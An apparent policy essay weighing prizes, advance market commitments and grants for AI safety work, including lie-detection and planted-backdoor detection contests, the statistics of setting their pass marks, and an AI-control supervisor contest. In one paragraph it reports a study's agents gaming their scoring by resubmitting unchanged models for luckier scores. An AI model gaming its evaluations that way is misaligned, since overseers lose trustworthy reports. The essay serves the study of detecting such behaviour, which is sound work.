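Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, designed its contest so that the teams detecting deception would not have the answer key that entrants used in 2023. *AI Interpretability* describes a competition in which red teams supply examples of deception by language models, and blue teams must detect them without knowing in advance which deceptive behaviours to look for. Schmidt Sciences' examples of such behaviour include excessive deference to users and knowingly harmful advice.

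Schmidt Sciences ran the call for red teams with NDIF, a research computing project, and Cadenza Labs. Each chosen team received $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing, with another $15,000 if its dataset met agreed specifications, according to *Request for Proposals, Red Team, Lie Detection Competition*. Applications closed on 31 March 2026. The lies had to be "on-policy", meaning that the model produced them itself instead of repeating lines a researcher had written. This makes the test more like real use and prevents a detector from learning to recognise text that the model would never have written.

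Tying the bonus to a specification is sensible. If the sponsors paid red teams for each detector they fooled, a team could profit by labelling honest mistakes as lies, since a detector would have no lie to find. But it is difficult to specify what counts as a lie. A false statement is a lie only if the model had the correct answer and gave a different one, so the red team needs evidence of what the model had learned. Designers can get some by asking the same question in several ways, or by training the fact into the model themselves. The ELK contest began from the fear that people might have no way to check what more capable models had learned.

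Blind detection rewards a method for finding something its developers were not told to expect, which is closer to a safety team's work than any of the earlier tests. As with the biothreat algorithms, though, a perfect result would not cover kinds of lies that no red team thought of. Such a test can also easily be too small. If blue teams have to sort five models into deceptive and honest ones, a team that guesses has a one-in-32 chance of getting all five right, so if 32 teams guess, it is more likely than not that at least one will appear to have a perfect detector. With 20 models, a guessing team would have only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right.

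Schmidt Sciences' page about the programme describes the competition in the future tense and gives no results. The organisation also offered much larger sums as grants. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* lists awards of $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years, with a deadline of 26 May 2026. The smallest grant is 12 times the most a red team could receive in cash. Schmidt Sciences asked for methods that detect deceptive behaviour and steer models away from it, and said that signs of meaningful progress in this pilot could lead to a significantly larger investment. The later money would therefore depend partly on results, although the grants themselves are push funding.

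### Whether a government has paid for such a result

The closest government precedent is TrojAI, a trojan detection competition that government researchers set up in 2019 at NIST, the US standards agency. Mazeika and colleagues credit TrojAI with exploring many kinds of models and tasks, and they designed their own challenge partly to answer questions it left open. They do not say whether TrojAI paid prize money. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, provided the prize money for their challenge.

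No clear example has come to light of a government promising money in advance to whoever solves an alignment or interpretability problem, though a small prize could have escaped notice among the hundreds that American agencies alone have run. A government body organised TrojAI's planted-behaviour test, but that does not show that a government has offered such a prize. The privacy prizes and the Manchester Prize were on related subjects, but did not offer money specifically for solving such a problem.

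## How a government could pay for a safety result

American lawmakers have written two bills and a discussion draft that would let a federal agency offer prizes for safety or interpretability research. These would probably be the first such prizes from any government. Policy groups and researchers have also made their own proposals. Most of these proposals leave it to someone else to define what a winner must achieve.

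### The AI Grand Challenges Act

The AI Grand Challenges Act would direct the National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly gives research grants, to set up a prize programme within a year of the bill becoming law. A first version failed to advance in 2024, and five lawmakers from both parties reintroduced the bill in February 2026, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI*.

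The U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* lists 16 categories of challenge. Fifteen are fields where people could apply AI, such as health, farming and energy. The last covers problems with AI itself, and groups safety and interpretability with robustness, explainability, transparency, privacy, content provenance and bias. The only contest the bill requires is on cancer, so the NSF could run the whole programme without offering a safety prize.

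The bill would give every winner at least $1 million in cash, and every winner of the cancer contest at least $10 million. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Sen. Cory Booker, *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), describes these sums as minimums for each competition, but the bill applies them to each winner. The difference matters for safety research because most results so far have been partial. The Alignment Research Center paid its 2022 winners $5,000 to $20,000 for promising ideas. An NSF contest could not make cash awards that small, but it could offer non-cash awards or pay only one or two winners.

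For each challenge, the NSF's director would write the winning conditions and would have to publish a problem statement, targets, success metrics and a protocol for checking entries. Outsiders would then know far more about these challenges than they do about the Pentagon's drone swarm prize. When choosing challenges, the director would have to consult the White House science office but not NIST, which organised the TrojAI tests, or DARPA, which has run more AI prizes than anyone. The bill also calls for challenges that are "specific, well-defined, and measurable", which favours the parts of safety research that already have a test.

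Congress.wiki's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of the House version, says the bill does not itself appropriate funds for the programme. The NSF could ask other agencies, states, companies and charities to contribute. An agency may not announce a prize until somebody has committed the money, so the programme could exist for years without offering one. If an AI company paid for a contest, the NSF could not consider the gift when picking winners. That ban does not cover the choice of challenge, so a company could pay for a contest on a problem that suited it.

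The Senate bill, S.3809, went to the Commerce Committee on 9 February 2026. PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), a bill-tracking page, still listed it there in June with no recorded activity, and no later action is known.

Two of the sponsors, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, have also proposed other versions of the prize programme. In April they introduced a broader bill, H.R. 8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its prize section has the same list and minimums but requires the NSF to consult NIST and DARPA. In June Obernolte released a discussion draft that would give the programme to the White House science office instead. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) lists interpretability and explainability as a priority area, alongside chip design, border security and five others. Interpretability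 would have a better chance of a contest under that draft than at the bottom of the NSF's list.

### What advocates would buy

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, wants Congress to fund interpretability in almost every available way, including grants, prizes, advance market commitments, tax credits and promises to be a product's first buyer. FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues that the work is urgent, citing an industry estimate that reliably understanding the inside of a model could take five to ten years and forecasts of human-level systems as early as 2027. FAS also wants agencies to favour interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work, by counting opacity against a system.

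FAS concedes in its memo that standard measures of interpretability may be premature, but it understates the problem this creates for its plan. An agency cannot pay extra for the more interpretable of two systems until it can tell which one that is, and a prize needs the same measure. FAS suggests that NIST start developing one. This work would have to come before most of the other spending.

Delaney's 2026 essay *AI safety prizes* is more selective. Delaney thinks prizes work when nobody can predict the winner, solutions are easy to check and the sponsor wants publicity. By those standards the best candidate is verification hardware, devices that let an outsider check what the chips in a data centre are doing. The AI Futures Project, for example, has proposed retrofitting data centres so that their chips can run finished models but not train new ones. A government could promise to buy a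 set number of such devices, or pay for a prototype that meets targets for cost and quality.

Delaney is pessimistic about writing a technical specification for alignment, or even for a narrow part of it. Interpretability is an intermediate case. Delaney cites a $50,000 contest, run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to find the hidden trigger in a model with public weights. But interpretability research changes direction so often that a prize tied to one technique could be irrelevant within a year.

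In a quick 2022 study of a very large alignment prize, Rethink Priorities identified the main bottleneck as finding a question worth that much, rather than money. The study, which took about 16 hours, suggested that before launch the sponsor check for near-consensus among alignment researchers, survey the people it hopes will enter, and have someone who doubts the whole idea attack the question. No published proposal for a government prize includes a question that could be put through those checks.

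### A draft prize for finding hidden behaviours

A planted-behaviour test is the easiest kind of interpretability prize to specify. The sponsor could take 20 copies of a model and toss a coin for each. If it lands heads, the sponsor trains the copy to have a hidden behaviour, such as recommending one company's products whenever a user mentions a deadline. If it lands tails, the sponsor trains the copy for just as long on harmless text. Entrants then say which copies have a hidden behaviour.

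The harmless training stops entrants from winning just by detecting that someone has altered a model, as some did in 2022. The coin tosses stop them from exploiting a known number of tampered models, as they could if the sponsor always tampered with exactly ten models.

An entrant who guesses has a one-in-two chance on each model. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and the number with at least 15 right is

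15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 21,700

so a guesser passes a mark of 15 with probability 2.1%. That looks safe until many people enter. If 50 entrants all guess independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0207)⁵⁰ ≈ 65%

and the sponsor will more likely than not pay somebody who knows nothing. With a pass mark of 18, only 211 patterns qualify, about one in 5,000, and the chance that any of the 50 passes falls to 1%.

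A higher pass mark also excludes more good methods. The table adds two methods that work, one that judges about 80% of models correctly in the long run and one that judges about 90% correctly.

| Pass mark | At least one of 50 guessers passes | 80% method passes | 90% method passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 65% | 80% | 99% |
| 18 of 20 | 1% | 21% | 68% |
| 85 of 100 | Practically never | 13% | 96% |

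With 20 models, the sponsor must either pay guessers or reject a 90% method about a third of the time, but with 100 it can avoid both. The extra models would cost little if they were small. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents retrained small models in about 30 minutes each on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 100 models would take 50 hours.

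The same study shows why the number of entries needs a limit. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 training methods that their agents had submitted for scoring and found cheating in 39. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Entrants could use such agents to submit many guesses. If the draft prize received 10,000 guessed entries, there would be an 87% chance that at least one got 18 or more of 20 right. The sponsor could cap entries per team. It could also retest every apparent winner on 20 fresh models, because a guesser has only about one chance in 25 million of reaching 18 both times.

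The sponsor would also need to start from a base model that nobody has released. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes experiments by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The researchers built one oracle from a model with a planted fixation on Italian food and another from a model with a planted fixation on military submarines. Each oracle caught the other model's fixation but often missed the one planted in the model it was built from. An investigator with a suspect model may have no clean version from which to build an oracle, so a contest that supplies one makes the task too easy. If the sponsor started from a public model, entrants would recognise it and download the original.

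If teams only had to label models, they could also win without understanding the hidden behaviour. For each model a team flags, the sponsor could require an input that brings out the behaviour, much as DARPA's cyber contest required an input that crashed the program. A computer can check these inputs automatically. The 2023 trojan contest showed that entrants may find accidental triggers instead of planted ones, so the sponsor could also ask for a short description of when the behaviour appears, and test whether it predicts the model's answers to new questions.

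### Behaviour that nobody planted

Like the trojan contests, the draft prize cannot measure how well a method would find a tendency that arose in ordinary training. Such a tendency may develop gradually, as millions of examples each change the model slightly, and may look quite different inside the model from anything the organisers planted.

The even split between tampered and clean models also makes every entrant's tool look more useful than it would be in practice because, as with deepfakes, real cases are probably much rarer. If 10 of every 1,000 models in use had a dangerous hidden behaviour, a tool that classified 90% of both tampered and clean models correctly would flag 9 of the 10, along with 99 clean ones. A sponsor who wants a usable tool should therefore set a separate limit on the false alarm rate and include enough clean models to measure it.

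The sponsor could close part of the gap by holding back half the prize money. Finalists would submit sealed reports on newly released models that nobody had tampered with, listing the faults they expected. A year later the sponsor would open the reports and pay for the faults that other researchers had since confirmed. Chen and colleagues suggest a related research project, training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI from what researchers had seen in earlier ones.

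Researchers mostly find the faults they look for, so under sealed reports a team that correctly reported something very strange might earn nothing because nobody had checked for it. A year might also produce only a handful of confirmed faults, too few to separate skill from luck. Sealed reports are still worth using as a second stage, because planting faults cannot produce natural ones.

### Cheap entries and expensive judges

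Chen and colleagues worked on ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, saw the scores and tried again. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also outperformed the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

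The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But a real prize would have the same imbalance, because nothing would stop an entrant from making 150 attempts privately before submitting.

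Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting graphics processors. The Grand Challenges Act's minimum purse would pay the model fees for about a thousand such runs. For a failure that already has good benchmarks, a government might get more by running the agents itself and publishing the results than by announcing a prize.

Their scoring rule would suit a prize, though. For each benchmark they calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

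closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The results from each benchmark were then combined with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root. If a method closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and 2% on a third, the ordinary average is 34%, but the geometric mean is 17%, and it would be zero if the third had not improved at all. The Manchester Prize lets a strong business plan compensate for weak safety, and a geometric mean would make that much harder.

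Agents are far less useful for judging work that has no benchmark. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected experienced safety researchers' preferences between AI-written research proposals and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had clear, confident opinions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Random guessing would score at least 60% on 92 pairs about one time in 25, and since this was the best score among several models, it may be partly due to luck. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models did very little reasoning. More time might raise both figures.

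The human figure should also worry a prize sponsor. Before the researchers discussed their disagreements, estimated agreement between them was 53%, barely better than chance. It rose to 68% after they talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues dropped opinions held without strong confidence. It reached 77% only when Baig and colleagues also limited the test to proposals with clearly different scores. A prize panel can't set aside uncertain judgments or close entries, and the close entries usually decide who gets the money.

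An entry to a panel prize can cost far less to produce than to judge. By Chen and colleagues' figures, one scored method cost about $6 in model fees. If four experts each spent an hour on an entry, at the $150 an hour the study paid its researchers, judging would cost $600 per entry, or about $960,000 for 1,601 entries, nearly as much as the minimum purse. Anyone could submit many plausible entries for about a hundredth of what the sponsor must spend to read them. An automatic first round would help wherever a test exists. Otherwise, the sponsor could charge a deposit and return it to every entrant whose work the judges found serious, though this would put off some students and independent researchers.

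### Four doubts about paying at all

Sceptics can object that the failures researchers can measure may be a small and relatively harmless part of the problem. Chen and colleagues provide evidence for this. Their agents could not work on failures that were too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and the methods they tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise. A large prize for measurable failures could also draw researchers away from those that can't be measured, a risk that Delaney raises about prizes in general.

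Part of the answer is to pay for the measurements. Obernolte's draft would have NIST run a prize for benchmarks of how well AI can automate jobs, and a similar contest could reward a reliable test for a safety failure that nobody had measured. The Inverse Scaling Prize came close to this. Its sponsors kept most of their money because the entries showed odd behavior more than dangerous behavior, so such a contest would cost little if it failed. The objection is still a good reason to put only a minority of a safety budget into prizes.

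A more practical difficulty is that outsiders cannot inspect or retrain the strongest models. Small models are a partial substitute. In Chen and colleagues' study, the methods kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, but the original models were small enough to retrain in half an hour. The study's one test near the frontier took place inside Anthropic, and an outside entrant could not have tried it. In that test, an agent improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using about 2,400 training examples. The improved model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

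A sponsor could test a company's model without either side giving up its secrets by using a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial of this by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both parties approved the code in advance, then the encrypted questions and the model's weights entered the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. That trial needed only questions and answers, but an interpretability tool has to read the model's internal activity, so the company would have to approve code that does so and limit what the code could send out. This seems feasible for a tool that returns a yes or no for each model, and harder for one that returns a detailed explanation.

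A safety result may also make AI more capable. Rethink Priorities listed this among the dangers of an alignment prize and offered no remedy. FAS considers it an advantage because it expects interpretability to help agencies adopt AI in more places. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but had no rule against improving these abilities.

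A sponsor could refuse to pay for methods that raise capability, but that would exclude the methods companies are most likely to adopt. Whether it should refuse depends on whether it thinks faster AI progress is itself a danger. The sponsor can avoid most of this argument by choosing the right goal, because a tool that finds hidden behaviour in a model does not make the model better at a customer's work, and a device that stops a data centre from training models slows AI development.

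The last doubt is whether a prize would fund research that would happen anyway. AI companies already do a lot of this research, and Chen and colleagues' study came out of Anthropic. Companies have a commercial reason to fix failures that customers notice, but much less reason to build tools that would let outsiders inspect their models, or hardware that would restrict their data centres. A public prize would therefore add most by rewarding those tools and that hardware.

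Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to people outside the leading companies, because outsiders respond more to cash. A government could instead let companies enter if they agree in writing, when they sign up, to publish their methods if they win. If a company won with something it had already built, the government would at least have paid for publication.

### Choosing between a prize, an AMC and a grant

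| Goal | Threshold prize | Advance market commitment | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification hardware | Suits a first prototype | Suits production, once a prototype works | Helps small teams reach a prototype |
| Detection tool | Suits it well, with a new hidden test each round | Could pay for a set number of inspections | Pays for building the tests |
| Theory of alignment | Works only for a precisely stated theorem | Has nothing to buy | Suits it best |

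Verification hardware is the easiest of the three to specify. A sponsor could require that a device let chips run finished models at nearly full speed, block or report any attempt at training, and withstand a month of attacks by a paid team with physical access to it. A threshold prize could pay for the first device to pass. But a government that wanted to check data centres would need thousands of units, and no company will voluntarily buy a device that limits its own machines. An advance market commitment (AMC) would guarantee the manufacturer a buyer. Unlike Britain's order for AI chips, it should come with a published specification and an independent judge.

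The devices have no use without a law or treaty that requires them, so the government would be left with hardware it couldn't use if negotiations failed. It could limit the loss by paying for the prototype now and making the larger order depend on an agreement, but the less likely manufacturers thought an agreement was, the less they would value that order. Some early spending is still easy to justify, because negotiators can hardly promise inspections that no existing device can carry out.

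The planted-behaviour prize is a reasonable start for detection tools, provided the sponsor writes new behaviours for every round. Delaney proposes a variant for AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its users. Entrants would use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches malicious actions by a stronger one. The supervisor would have to reach a minimum success rate within a fixed computing budget. Both contests have a clear pass mark, but a tool that wins this year may miss the failures of next year's models.

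An advance market commitment (AMC) could address the problem of safety tools going out of date by paying for use. The government could promise to buy, for example, 200 inspections of advanced models at a fixed price from the developer of any tool that passed the latest test. Developers would then have to keep their tools up to date to keep earning money. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has a similar idea of a government as first buyer, though it doesn't set out the terms.

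A sponsor can specify very little about what a theory of alignment must achieve. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with great confidence that the problem is solved, but doubts that a single payment at the end is best when progress is likely to come in many small steps. Researchers would also need an income until the prize was paid. A threshold prize could work for a narrower result stated as a theorem, because a proof is much easier to check than to find, though the proof would not show that the theorem's assumptions hold for real models.

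One of Delaney's readers proposed paying with hindsight. For each year from 2027 onwards, a jury would award $10 million to whoever had most helped things go well that year. In each of the following nine years, a new jury would award another $10 million for the same year. Covering ten years this way would cost $1 billion. The later juries would know which ideas had turned out to matter, which the judges of a new proposal cannot. But researchers would have to trust a promise that runs for 20 years, and the awards would still depend on the jurors' tastes.

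Researchers also lose from the delay. Delaney argues that a donor whose investments are growing quickly does better to pay later. Another reader replied that the saving disappears if researchers could earn the same returns, because they would discount the later payment by the same proportion. Most researchers cannot invest money they have not received, and they have rent to pay in the meantime. For theoretical research, a government would do better to fund salaries now through grants and treat any hindsight award as a supplement.
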